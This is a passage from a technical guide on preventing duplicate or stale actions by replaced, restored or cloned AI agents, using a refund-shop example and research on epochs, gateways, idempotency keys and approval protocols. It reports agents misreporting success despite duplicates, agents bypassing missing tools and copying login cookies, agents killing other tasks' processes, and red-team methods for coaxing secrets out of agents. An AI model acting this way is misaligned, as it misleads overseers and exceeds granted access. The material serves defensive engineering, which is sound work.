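Each service also has to receive the new epoch separately. If B raises the epoch at the payment database but not at the store-credit system, the store-credit system will continue to accept A under epoch 7. A gateway that handles calls to both can keep a single record of the highest epoch, so B has to raise it only once. Comparing epochs also shuts A out only if A cannot obtain a new epoch for itself.

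### A current epoch and an outdated plan

B can have the right epoch and still pay the wrong amount. Suppose A saved a plan to refund €400, but the customer then decided to keep one of the items, so the shop owes only €250. B takes over under epoch 8, finds A's plan and sends €400. The payment service accepts the request because B is the current holder. Jarmak makes the same point about coding agents, where having the current epoch only makes a change eligible for normal validation.

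B might make this mistake even after reading the latest version of the order. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) first ran 30 workflows in which agents passed plans to one another without any check. Only 3 of the agents carrying out the plans had an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement in memory and still followed the old plan. The researchers defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat the result as a reason for further tests.

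The PlanFence system saves each plan with links to the exact versions of the records it came from. Before a protected action, such as a payment, it follows the links and gets the current version of each record from its owner. If B's saved plan came from version 3 of the order and the current version is 4, PlanFence has the agent make a new plan from version 4 and checks again. If that check also fails, or if a link is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

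The researchers then tested PlanFence in 30 workflows with five agents each, changing the requirement once between planning and action. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. So did a comparison system that kept all the records in one central store, which suggests that the saved links matter more than where the records are stored. An agent that only refreshed its memory acted on the old plan every time, but this was a weak comparison because the agent refreshed after choosing its action. When the researchers moved the refresh earlier, 28 of the 30 agents chose the right action, but none of those workflows ended correctly because a second agent, still reading old information, reversed the change.

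PlanFence's check took between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action over simulated mobile networks, less than a typical model call in the same experiments. The application has to record the links and declare which records matter. If the shop doesn't declare the customer's latest message as an input to the refund, PlanFence won't detect that it has changed. Frequent changes can also stop work altogether. When relevant records changed twice a second and each new plan took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials.

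PlanFence also leaves a short gap between its last check and the action, and in one test a record changed during that gap. A shop that keeps orders and payments in the same database can close the gap by sending the order's version number with the refund and checking that number in the same transaction as the epoch.

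## What can be done when the external service cannot check an epoch?

Suppose the shop now sends its refunds through an outside payment company that, like many such services, does not check epochs. When A's late request arrives at second 50, the company finds that the key is valid and pays the refund.

The shop can put a gateway in front of the service and check the epoch there, or it can send the refund under an idempotency key so that a repeat has no effect. It usually needs both, because a gateway can't recall a request it has already forwarded, and an idempotency key for the refund doesn't stop A from issuing a store credit instead.

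### What the gateway does

The gateway holds the only copy of the payment key. An instance that wants to send a refund calls the gateway and includes its job and epoch:

```
handle(request):                   # at the gateway
    caller = the instance behind this connection
    in one transaction:
        if caller != holder[request.job]
           or request.epoch != epoch[request.job]:
            refuse
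        save the request as "outcome unknown"
    forward the request with the real payment key
    save the service's answer
```

The scheduler changes the `holder` and `epoch` records when it replaces an instance. When instance A calls at second 50 with epoch 7, the gateway refuses because the recorded epoch has been 8 since second 31. The fence at the payment database accepted A until a request with epoch 8 arrived. The gateway avoids this gap as long as it reads the scheduler's own records, but using a cached copy would reintroduce it.

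The gateway also concentrates risk. If it goes down, no instance can pay anyone, and an intruder who takes it over gets every credential it holds.

### LeaseGuard's broker

LeaseGuard applies this kind of check to files, processes, network sockets, locks and computing capacity on one machine. It is designed to stop an agent with administrator rights from completing its own task by killing another task's process or overwriting that task's files. It doesn't cover outside services, but it is one of the few such designs with a published evaluation.

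A program called the broker checks each action an agent proposes before it is executed. For each protected resource, the broker keeps a lease that records the task and account that own it, the expiry time and a test of whether that task is still healthy. The broker first converts the action's target to a standard name, so that the agent can't avoid a lease by using an alias. It then looks up the lease, runs the health test and works out what the action would do. If the action would destroy something that another healthy task depends on, the broker refuses it unless the agent has an override for that exact operation and resource. It may also offer an alternative, such as another port, or tell the agent to wait.

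LeaseGuard's developers tested two small open models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, on 60 conflict scenarios. When only a prompt told the agents to preserve other tasks, they displaced a healthy task in 73.3% of runs. With LeaseGuard, they never did, and the share of runs in which the old task survived and the new one also succeeded rose from 21.7% to 91.7%. A lock that made agents take turns was no better than no protection, because the agent still carried out the destructive action when its turn came. A fixed list of forbidden operations prevented all the damage but also blocked most of the work.

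The first version of the broker accepted a task's identifier as proof of ownership, so a requester could displace the task by copying its identifier. The next version also checks the authenticated account. The same fault would be serious in a payment gateway. In the shop, it would let A pass as B by writing B's name and epoch 8 in its request. The gateway therefore has to identify the caller from something the model can't control, such as the connection's certificate.

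Both versions still let a new instance destroy a healthy task that had lost its lease after missing a renewal. *LeaseGuard* reports an average decision time of 0.086 milliseconds, so delay is no reason to skip the check. The scenarios were synthetic, and larger models might find ways around the broker that the two tested models did not try.

### No other route to the service

The gateway can block A's requests only if A has to send them through it. An instance can bypass the gateway if it finds a payment key in an old settings file or has access to a browser logged in to the payment company's website.

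NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests on AI agents by a team that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Many programs receive their secrets as environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in the program's environment, but an agent that can run commands can print all of these variables. The team also found tokens in code repositories, command histories and the files where command-line tools save their logins.

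Blocking outbound network connections stopped the testers from sending the secrets out directly, but they then obtained several through the chat window. They had the agent run ordinary-looking workflows that were bound to fail, pretended to discover with it that the failure involved a secret, and persuaded it to show them the secret. Prompt instructions and separate models that judged the agent's output did not reliably prevent this.

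In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) report similar tests at Okta, an identity and access management company. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on a personal computer. In one test, the agent ran on a model without the usual safety restrictions and had to fill in an enquiry form on a mock pie shop's website. It put its whole store of credentials in the email field, including a password, an API key and a GitHub token, although nobody had asked for them.

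An agent running on a better-protected model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, also leaked a login token. In this test, an attacker had taken over the user's account on Telegram, the messaging service used to control the agent. The agent agreed to show the token in a terminal window instead of in the chat, where posting it would have been a security risk. The attacker reset the agent so that it lost the conversation, then asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent one that showed the token.

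OpenClaw also found routes that the testers hadn't provided. When it had no browser tool, it fetched a website with a command-line program. When its own browser profile wasn't logged in to X, it accepted a suggestion to copy the login cookies from another profile, but the attempt failed for technical reasons.

Neither report gives success rates, and in some of Okta's tests the agent had very broad access. The tests do show that the shop can't rely on telling a model to keep a secret. As Kirk and Daly put it, "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." Even after a superseded instance stops, anyone who obtained the payment key from it can still use the key without going through the gateway.

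The shop should therefore give the payment key only to the gateway and replace any key that instances held before. NVIDIA recommends blocking outbound connections by default and allowing only the addresses a task needs, enforced by controls the agent can't change. For the refund agent, the list might contain the gateway and the model provider. The store-credit system and the finance department's email need to be behind the gateway too, since A might try those next.

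### Approving one use of a secret

Keeping the key in the gateway stops an instance from copying it, but a manipulated instance that has authority can still ask for the wrong payment. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a person, the *authorizer*, approves each use of a secret. The agent is the *requester*, and the *custodian* stores the secret and makes the call.

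Suppose A wants to refund €400. It proposes an exact operation, including the order, the amount, an expiry time and the number of times the approval may be used. The custodian adds a random value that works once and expires within minutes. A manager reads the operation on a trusted device and approves it, and the device signs

hash(label, random value, hash(operation)).

The device also derives a key that unlocks the custodian's encrypted store, and sends the key and the signature to the custodian together as the *grant*. The custodian uses up the random value, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has changed €400 to €4,000, the hash is different and the check fails. If the check succeeds, the custodian unlocks the payment key, sends the refund and returns only the result to A.

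Because the unlocking key comes from the manager's device, a thief who copies the custodian's disk can't read the secrets on it. Someone who can read the custodian's memory during a payment can still get them, unless the custodian runs on protected hardware. Yu and colleagues prove the other six of the protocol's seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also rated ten alternatives using public documentation. Only two, Aegis and IronClaw, fully protected the secret from a compromised agent, and neither tied an approval to a specific operation. The protocol adds less than a millisecond per call, not counting the time the manager takes to decide.

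A single-use grant prevents some duplicates, because the custodian refuses a second attempt to redeem it, even from an agent restored to the moment after the approval. But if instances A and B each propose the €400 refund, a busy manager may approve both, and each grant can then be redeemed once. The protocol doesn't record which instance currently has the job, so a custodian in the shop would still have to check the epoch. The custodian could also lose the payment company's reply after using up the grant.

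### Requests the gateway has already forwarded

Suppose A sends a refund request to the gateway at second 30, while A still has authority. The gateway forwards the request, B takes over at second 31, and the payment company processes A's request at second 33. The gateway worked correctly, but B will issue the refund again unless it learns about A's request.

This is why the gateway saves each request before forwarding it, in the same transaction as the check. When B takes over, the gateway has either saved each of A's requests or will refuse it. B can read the saved list and deal with each request marked "outcome unknown" before sending anything. If the gateway saved requests only after sending them, a crash between the two steps would mean that B did not know about a refund A had already sent.

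B can see from the saved list which requests are in doubt, but not whether they succeeded. If the gateway crashed before saving the payment company's answer, it can't determine the outcome from its own records, for the reason Andreakis proved about a sender's records. It then has to ask the company, so it needs permission to read past refunds as well as to make new ones. Andreakis warns that operators who grant only write access lose this option without noticing.

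### One key for one refund

With an idempotency key, either instance can resend the refund request without finding out what happened to the earlier one. This works only if A and B use the same key, and B can't get the key from A.

The shop can create the key before any agent starts. When a warehouse worker accepts the returned goods, the shop's database records that it owes the customer a refund and gives the record a number, say R-81. Ordinary code then uses "refund-R-81" as the key for every attempt. A sends this key under epoch 7 and B sends the same key under epoch 8, so the customer gets €400 only once.

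| How the shop chooses the key | If A and B both send the €400 refund |
|---|---|
| Each instance makes up a random key | The keys differ and the customer gets €800 |
| Job number and epoch | The keys differ and the customer gets €800 |
| Fingerprint of the request's contents | The customer gets €800 if the wording differs |
| Number of the refund record | The keys match and the customer gets €400 |

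A fingerprint of the contents can also make the service skip a payment that is owed. If the customer later returns a second item worth €400, the new request may have the same contents as the first, and the service would treat it as a repeat and not pay. Andreakis therefore recommends deriving the key once, from the record of what is owed, and never changing it on a retry.

Stripe, a payment company, returns the original result when a request repeats an earlier key with the same details, but returns an error if the details differ. An agent could easily trigger this error by rewording the note to the customer. The gateway can avoid it by saving the full request with the key the first time and resending it unchanged on each retry.

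Sometimes A and B request different refund amounts. If A sent €400 from an outdated plan and B correctly works out €250, the company rejects B's request because A's refund already has that key. The shop should then have someone check the order. If B retried with a new key, the customer would receive €650 in total.

### Why looking first can fail and a key doesn't

If the service has no idempotency keys, an agent might check the list of refunds before paying again, but Li proves that this can't always work. When A's request times out at minute 0, the network may have lost it, or the service may still carry it out at minute 15.

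1. If the network lost the request, the customer gets the money only if an instance sends the refund again. A method that always completes the refund within 10 minutes must therefore resend it by minute 10.
2. If the request is merely late, an instance finds exactly the same evidence during those 10 minutes, namely a timeout and no refund on the list.
3. The method depends only on this evidence, so it resends the refund by minute 10 in this case too.
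4. At minute 15 the service carries out the original request, and the customer has €800.

The same argument works for any time limit. If the method always finishes within time *T* and the list of refunds can lag by *λ*, any request delayed by more than *T* + *λ* produces a duplicate. A method that never resends avoids the duplicate but leaves the customer without a refund when the request is lost. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because B can then wait that long plus the lag before checking the list. Few services publish such a limit.

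Li's second proposition is that keys are enough to ensure exactly one payment. It assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and continues an interrupted batch where it stopped. The client resends the request with the same key until it receives an answer, so the service pays at least once. It pays at most once because every copy of the request has that key, including any still in the network or delivered twice.

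The proof describes a single client, but no step depends on which instance sends a copy, so it also covers A and B if they use the same key. It assumes that the service eventually answers and does not delete the key before then.

### What LIMBO measured

Li tested how often agents duplicate writes with a benchmark called LIMBO. It simulates six services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. Agents carry out tasks such as invoicing several customers, and LIMBO injects one of twelve kinds of fault at a chosen write. A ledger records every effect that took place, and the grading program uses it, rather than the agent's report, to count duplicates.

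The study covers 25,930 runs, or *episodes*, in September 2026. It tested nine models from five providers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A harness is the program around the model that runs its tools. Most episodes used a minimal harness, and others used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI.

When the service had completed a write and only its reply was lost, the six frontier models checked before trying again and duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the request was still in flight, the frontier models made the same check, found nothing and often sent the write again, causing duplicates in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 25%.

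Many agents that waited before resending did not wait long enough. After the error, they waited only for the documented lag in the service's list, but the late request reached the service 90 seconds after the agent sent it and then took more time to appear on the list. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent the write produced a duplicate.

When the network delivered one request twice (*redelivery*), the frontier models' duplicate rate was 74%. The agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything, so a more careful model does no better. Only a key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

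LIMBO's normal services accept keys on only some writes. Li changed them to accept a key on every write that wasn't already safe to repeat, and reran four of the models. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with keys on some writes | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Write completed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
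| Write completed, server reports an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used the keys wrongly. There were no duplicates among the 432 late requests that an agent sent again under the original key. In 56 others, the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and the service carried out the write twice both times. Li suggests having the harness fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies. A gateway can also do this.

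Waiting was a poor substitute for keys unless the delay was short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a program that held each retry for two minutes and then checked the list produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Using keys, attached automatically where the agent left them out, produced exactly one effect in 94% of episodes and took 1.5 minutes.

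The choice of harness made almost no difference, but automatic retries lowered the share of episodes in which each action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. Many software libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the program that called them. The share fell because the library had created the duplicate before the model could check anything. The shop should turn off such retries for any write without a key.

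In one case, telling GPT-6 Sol that a safety layer would verify each write before repeating it also backfired. The model asked a human for help less often, and its rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check couldn't find requests still in flight either.

The agent reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% of all such episodes it also listed nothing as uncertain. So when the shop makes its regular comparison of refunds owed and refunds made, it has to look for duplicates as well as omissions.

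LIMBO's services are simulated, and Li registered the study's plan before adding the test with keys on every write. Every task also included an instruction to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, six of the models duplicated late requests in 71% of episodes instead of 58%, so the published rates may be too low for ordinary instructions. More important for the shop, LIMBO tests one agent that retries its own request and can find its earlier key in its context, whereas B has never seen A's context. If the models had to invent the keys, a replacement would probably choose a different one, and the improvement from 28% to 4% would not apply.

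### After the service deletes the key

A service that kept every key forever would make repeats permanently harmless. Andreakis proves that with such a record, each owed item counts exactly once as long as the sender delivers it at least once. Real services delete old keys:

| Service | How long it can recognise a repeat, according to Andreakis |
|---|---|
| Stripe | At least 24 hours, after which it may delete the key |
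| Kafka | One day by default after a producer goes quiet, sometimes less |
| Cloud message queues that preserve order | Typically 5 minutes after accepting the message |

After that, the service treats a repeat as a new request. Andreakis gives a proved example in which the receiver stores only its most recent entries. After one crash, the receiver correctly ignores a resent item. After another crash and resend, it no longer has the original entry, so it accepts the item again, even though the sender followed the rules throughout.

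Suppose A sends the €400 refund on Friday at 18:00 and the reply is lost. The shop's agents then go down for the weekend. On Monday at 9:00, 63 hours later, B resends the refund under the key "refund-R-81". If Stripe has deleted the key by then, it refunds another €400.

The service must therefore keep keys for longer than the longest possible recovery, which Andreakis breaks down as

key retention > longest outage + delay before someone responds + time to catch up + safety margin.

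If an outage lasts 6 hours, someone takes another 10 hours to respond and the backlog then takes 4 hours to clear, a 24-hour limit leaves a margin of 4 hours. A 5-minute limit covers quick retries but hardly any recovery that involves a person.

The gateway can enforce the limit by recording when it first sent each key and refusing to resend the request automatically once the service may have deleted the key. B must then look for the refund at the payment company. By Monday, Friday's request has almost certainly either gone through or disappeared, so this check is far more reliable than it would have been a few seconds after the timeout. The refund is easier to find if the gateway put "R-81" in its description. The shop can't replace the check with a longer-lasting list of its own, because that list would have the same gap between sending a request and recording the result.

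### Services without keys

Some services, such as a basic webhook (an address that accepts messages from other programs), accept no keys and offer no way to look up past requests. For these, Andreakis advises the operator to decide in advance whether to risk a duplicate or an omission. The shop might resend a shipping notice, since a second copy is only a nuisance. It should not resend a payment that may already have gone through, because it can still pay the customer later but may not get a duplicate back.

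The gateway can apply this rule by refusing to repeat an uncertain payment until a person has checked it. In LIMBO, frontier models that had no way to check a write often did something similar on their own. When the write had gone through at least in part, they asked a human operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the write in 13%. They duplicated about 30% of comparable writes that they could look up, because they trusted a list that didn't yet include the late request. LIMBO's operator could read the ledger and answered within 15 simulated minutes, but the shop's employee may have to phone the payment company.

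## What happens when an agent is restored from a checkpoint or cloned?

In the examples so far, A and B were separate instances with different epochs. After a restore, the shop may have one instance that has no record of a refund it already issued. After cloning, the shop may have two instances with the same epoch and credentials.

### What a restore brings back

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint resets what the checkpoint saved and leaves everything else unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve checkpoint systems for agents and sorted them by what they save. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and workflow progress. The agents Hermes and Cline mainly save the project's files. E2B, a service that runs agents in cloud sandboxes, saves the whole sandbox, including the memory of running programs. None of them can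 save or restore a payment company's records.

Restoring a checkpoint may reset only part of an agent's state, and that part may no longer match the rest. In one attack that Wu and colleagues built, Cline added a forwarding rule to a test mailbox, then switched to a real mailbox for a read-only check. The attacker made the check fail, and the user restored the task to just before Cline added the rule. Cline added the rule again, but the mail service was still set to the real mailbox, so real mail went to the forwarding address. In another attack, Hermes restored files from before it had removed malware but kept the scan result from after the removal, so it released the infected version as clean.

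Their attack on LangGraph makes an agent pay twice. LangGraph saves its state when a step of the workflow finishes. In the test workflow, a single step sent the payment and fetched the receipt, and the attacker controlled the receipt service. The payment went through, but the receipt service returned an error, so the step never finished. LangGraph went back to the last saved state, in which the user had approved the payment but the agent had not yet made it, and the agent paid again under the same approval.

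Saving before paying doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues took 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and injected a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. An agent that acts first may pay the customer twice, and one that saves first may not pay at all. These figures are for a crash at the worst possible moment. In 1,735 runs of standard benchmark tasks, only 2.3% left an outside effect that the restored agent had no record of, mainly because few of those tasks used outside services.

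*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a recovery system that rebuilds an agent's context from a log, so that the agent doesn't repeat model or tool calls from before the checkpoint. The double payment comes from repeating calls made after the checkpoint, so the agent also needs a record of those calls that the restore doesn't erase.

### Why the repeated request looks new

In the bank transfer described earlier, the restored agent made up a new reference number because its checkpoint was saved before it had made up the first number. An ordinary program that picks a random number after its checkpoint has the same fault, and its developer can fix it by saving the number before using it. Doing this for an agent fixes only the number, because the model also rewrites the rest of the request and may change the note, the amount or even the tool. Wu and colleagues restored agents and reran the later steps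 three times under the same conditions. In 67.7% of the 1,735 cases, a rerun differed from the original in a way that could affect the task's outcome.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect on payments with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B. A simulated bank rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already received. The checkpoint came after the agent verified the payment and before it paid. All 10 restored runs paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a checkpoint did. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicates, but ten runs with one model can't give a precise rate. If the true rate were 80%, ten duplicates in a row would happen about one time in nine.

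Their survey of twelve frameworks found at least 45 reported issues, which suggests that the fault is widespread. The reports include duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow automation tool. None of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and said it was hard to fix in the current architecture, and Google's documentation for its agent kit warns that a rewind can't undo outside effects. The count doesn't show how often agents repeat calls, and some reports don't involve a restore, such as those of Claude Code tools running again after the user approved them.

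### An approval used twice

Restoring an agent can also bring back permission that it has already used. In Zheng and colleagues' example of the employee who rewinds an agent, the agent has already used a manager's single-use token to delete one customer's data. The rewind restores the token, and the employee tells the agent to delete another customer's data.

The outcome depends on how the server checks the token. A server that verifies only the signature will accept the same token again. In the experiment, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded against such a server, and all attempts failed when the server kept a list of spent tokens. Two attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the result follows from the design.

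ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps its record outside the agent. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and reference numbers:

- If the call has the same meaning as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without carrying out the call. This is a *replay*.
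- If the meaning differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the earlier entry. The call can go ahead only as an explicit *fork*, with a new branch identifier.
- If the call would use a spent credential, ACRFence informs the agent before it tries.

If the refund agent pays €400, returns to its checkpoint and requests €400 again with a reworded note, under this rule it would get the first answer back and the customer would get no second payment. If it requested €250 instead, the request would be blocked until someone declared a fork. An agent or employee who can declare forks freely could use one to get around the block.

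Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody has measured how often the comparing model would be wrong. It could mistake a second refund that the shop really owes for a repeat, and an attacker could word a request to mislead it. If the crash came before the answer was logged, ACRFence would have nothing to replay, and the shop would have to ask the payment company. If the shop already has a fixed number for each refund, comparing those numbers is safer than asking a model whether two requests mean the same thing. The model would be more useful for actions that have no such record. There is little research on these questions, and *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

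### A new token for the same approval

A list of spent tokens doesn't prevent a repeated action if the agent can get another token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The issuer creates a token and the transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only tokens creates a second one for the same confirmation, and another $500 leaves the account even though each token was used only once.

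Researchers tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions under four kinds of uncertain outcome. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent made an equivalent request again.

| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24.0% |

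To handle these repeats safely, the issuer must check whether the approval has any uses left. CapLease, Xu and colleagues' system, keeps one record for each confirmation and the exact action it covers, along with the number of permitted uses. If an agent asks again, even from another session, the issuer returns the existing record without adding a use.

Each use goes through three states. For the €400 refund, they would work as follows:

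| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The manager has approved the refund, but no instance has started it | One instance can claim it, or the manager can revoke it |
| Prepared | An instance has claimed it, and the system has fixed its idempotency key | After a crash, an instance resends the request under the same key |
| Committed | The payment company has returned a receipt with that key | Nothing more, because the approval is spent |

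The change from issued to prepared is atomic, so if A and B both try to claim the refund, only one succeeds. For the same reason, a revocation by the manager either comes before the claim, and no instance can start, or comes after it, and the refund goes ahead. The prepared state is similar to the "outcome unknown" entry that the shop's gateway saves before forwarding a request.

CapLease produced no duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the process at twelve points, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. Ordinary single-use tokens allowed a second execution after every equivalent request. SUDP's single-use grants did too, because the agent could get a new grant from the same confirmation. Both results were nearly certain in advance, since an issuer that records only tokens has no basis for refusing a new one.

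CapLease gives the agent's program a signed document that describes the approval. Server Ledger, a system used for comparison, keeps the same records but gives the program only a reference to them. Server Ledger prevented duplicates just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting record and its atomic changes. The shop could add the three states to its gateway's database without adopting a new kind of token.

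#### Where CapLease fails

CapLease can't prevent duplicates at a service that ignores idempotency keys. Xu and colleagues included such a service as a control, and it produced duplicates when the process crashed before the receipt arrived.

CapLease also relies on correct descriptions of the tools and of where instructions came from. With correct descriptions, it allowed no unsafe actions in 9,584 test cases. An unsafe action got through in 97.1% of the cases when the researchers labelled tools that change things as read-only, in 94.1% when they labelled outside content as coming from the user, and in 1.5% when they left out the organisation's policy. CapLease can limit an approval to one use, but it can't detect whether the approval was wrongly granted.

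Rewording is also a problem here, because the system must recognise when two differently worded calls would do the same thing. In a test with 648 pairs of calls, the system missed 13.9% of the equivalent pairs. After the researchers added rules for each tool, it missed 0.9%.

As with SUDP, a manager who approves the same refund twice allows two payments. The shop can avoid this by attaching the approval to refund record R-81, so that a later request for R-81 returns the first decision.

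An agent that still has authority benefits from knowing why the system refused its request. In 100 tasks under attack, agents given only a refusal safely completed 9. Agents given a structured reason safely completed 37, and those given guidance for a new plan based on the reason safely completed 55.

### Clones with the same epoch

Suppose the shop takes a snapshot of B while B has epoch 8, then starts a second sandbox from that snapshot. On E2B, the original keeps running after the snapshot, and one snapshot can start several sandboxes. The shop now has two instances, B1 and B2. Both have epoch 8 in memory, and both have the private key for B's certificate unless that key is stored in hardware.

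Clones B1 and B2 both send epoch 8, which matches the epoch in the payment database, so the database accepts requests from both. The gateway also accepts both, because it checks that the caller is the current holder and has the current epoch, and both clones identify as B. Epochs distinguish an earlier holder from a later one, but the scheduler never passed the job from B1 to B2, so the clones have the same epoch.

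The fixed key "refund-R-81" prevents a second payment if both clones send the refund. But B2's model may output a different action from B1's. If B1 refunds €400 and B2 issues €400 in store credit, both services accept epoch 8 and the customer receives €800 in total.

Clones can also cause a refund to go missing. A snapshot copies the internal state of a program's random-number generator. If the shop starts two agents from one snapshot to serve two customers, both may generate the same "random" idempotency key. The payment company would then treat the second customer's refund as a repeat or reject it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* warns about duplicate identifiers of this kind. Restoring an agent can cause the opposite problem, where one refund gets two keys.

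Several remedies exist, and they fail in different situations:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A new identity on every start or restore | Copies that share an epoch or identifiers | A copy that receives no signal that it is a copy, or ignores it |
| A sequence number on each request, checked by the service | Two different requests under one number | An unwanted clone that acts first |
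| A counter that cannot go backwards | Old saved state passing as current | Two copies that never consult the counter |

### How Active Directory detects a restored machine

Nothing in a cloned program's own memory shows that it was copied, so the signal has to come from outside. For virtual machines, it can come from the hypervisor, the software that runs them. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* explains that the hypervisor can give each machine a generation identifier and change it when the machine starts from a snapshot or template. Programs inside the machine can then discard values they must not share with a copy.

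Microsoft uses this signal in Active Directory, the system in which many organisations keep their user accounts. Servers called domain controllers each hold a copy of the directory and send their changes to one another. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that each controller numbers its changes and that its database has an identifier, the InvocationID. Other controllers record the highest change number they have received for each InvocationID and request only later changes.

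Restoring a controller from an old snapshot used to break this scheme without warning. The controller went back to an earlier number and reused the numbers that followed for different changes. The other controllers skipped these changes because they already had changes with those numbers. New accounts and passwords could be missing from some controllers while the replication logs showed no errors.

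Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* works through the newer method with two controllers, DC1 and DC2:

1. An administrator takes a snapshot of DC1 when its latest change is number 100.
2. DC1 adds 100 users and reaches number 200. DC2 receives these changes and records that it has everything from DC1's current identity up to 200.
3. The administrator restores the snapshot. DC1 returns to number 100 and no longer has the new users. The hypervisor gives the machine a new generation identifier.
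4. Before saving its next change, DC1 compares the generation identifier in its database with the machine's current one. They differ, so DC1 adopts a new InvocationID and discards its stock of numbers for creating account identifiers. It then saves changes 101 to 250 under the new identity.

DC2 has received nothing under the new identity, so it requests all of these changes. DC1 also recovers the 100 lost users from DC2.

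A restored refund agent needs much the same treatment. Before it acts on an external system again, it should get a new epoch and discard any tokens and reference numbers in its memory. It should then read the gateway's list of past requests, because the gateway, like DC2, still has the record that the agent lost.

#### Permission to be a clone

A clone can have a new identifier without having permission to operate. To clone a domain controller, an administrator must put a configuration file on the copy. The copy then contacts an existing controller, which checks that the original has permission to create clones. The copy doesn't answer network requests until it has its own name and account.

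If the file is missing, the copy still changes its InvocationID, so it can't reuse change numbers. But it keeps running under the original's name, and Microsoft advises removing it from the network as soon as possible. An agent clone with a new instance identifier is in a similar position until the scheduler gives it a job.

For a planned clone, the scheduler can use epochs to distinguish the original from the copy. It takes the snapshot of B while the epoch is 8, raises the epoch to 9, sends 9 to the original through a channel that the snapshot doesn't include, and only then starts the copy. Once a service has received epoch 9, it rejects the copy's requests because they still carry epoch 8. This works only if the copy can't use B's credentials to request epoch 9 for itself.

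#### When the signal fails

The method depends on the hypervisor providing a generation identifier. Without one, a copy that has the configuration file starts in a repair mode that keeps it off the network, but a copy without the file starts normally and may become a duplicate. A backup product can also fail to change the identifier during a restore. Dell's *NVP-vProxy* describes restores that left the identifier as it was at the time of the backup, so the controller could reuse old numbers.

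Many agent restores would not change the identifier either. When LangGraph reloads an earlier state from its database, the virtual machine keeps running, so the hypervisor has no virtual machine restore to report. The framework, or the program that calls it, has to request the new epoch.

Microsoft's *Virtual machine generation identifier* tells developers to read the identifier again just before an operation such as saving to a database, but a snapshot can still fall between that reading and the operation. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* concludes that something outside the machine must hold back the machine's actions until its programs have adjusted. It proposes SysGenId, a Linux version of the identifier that lets the host wait until every program using it has acknowledged the change. The shop's sandbox software could do the same by having the gateway block a restored sandbox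 until it has registered again.

### Numbering every request

If no signal reaches the clones, the gateway may still detect them by checking request numbers. It stores the next number it expects for each job and epoch, and the program around the model attaches a number to each request. Suppose B had sent four requests when the shop cloned it. B1 sends a refund as number 5, and the gateway then expects number 6. B2 also starts from four, so it sends a store credit as number 5. The gateway refuses the store credit because it already has a different request with that number.

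If the second request is identical to the first, the gateway can return the saved answer, because the sender may be retrying after a lost reply. A different request under the same number means two copies are running or one instance has returned to an old state, unless the agent has only reworded its retry. To rule that out, the program should save each request and resend it unchanged. When requests conflict, the gateway should suspend the job until someone determines which instance should continue. It should not tell B2 to try again with number 6, because the clone would then get past the check.

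The gateway can't tell from request numbers which clone is the right one. If B2 acts first, the gateway accepts B2's requests as the normal sequence and refuses B1's. If B1 never sends anything, the gateway detects no conflict.

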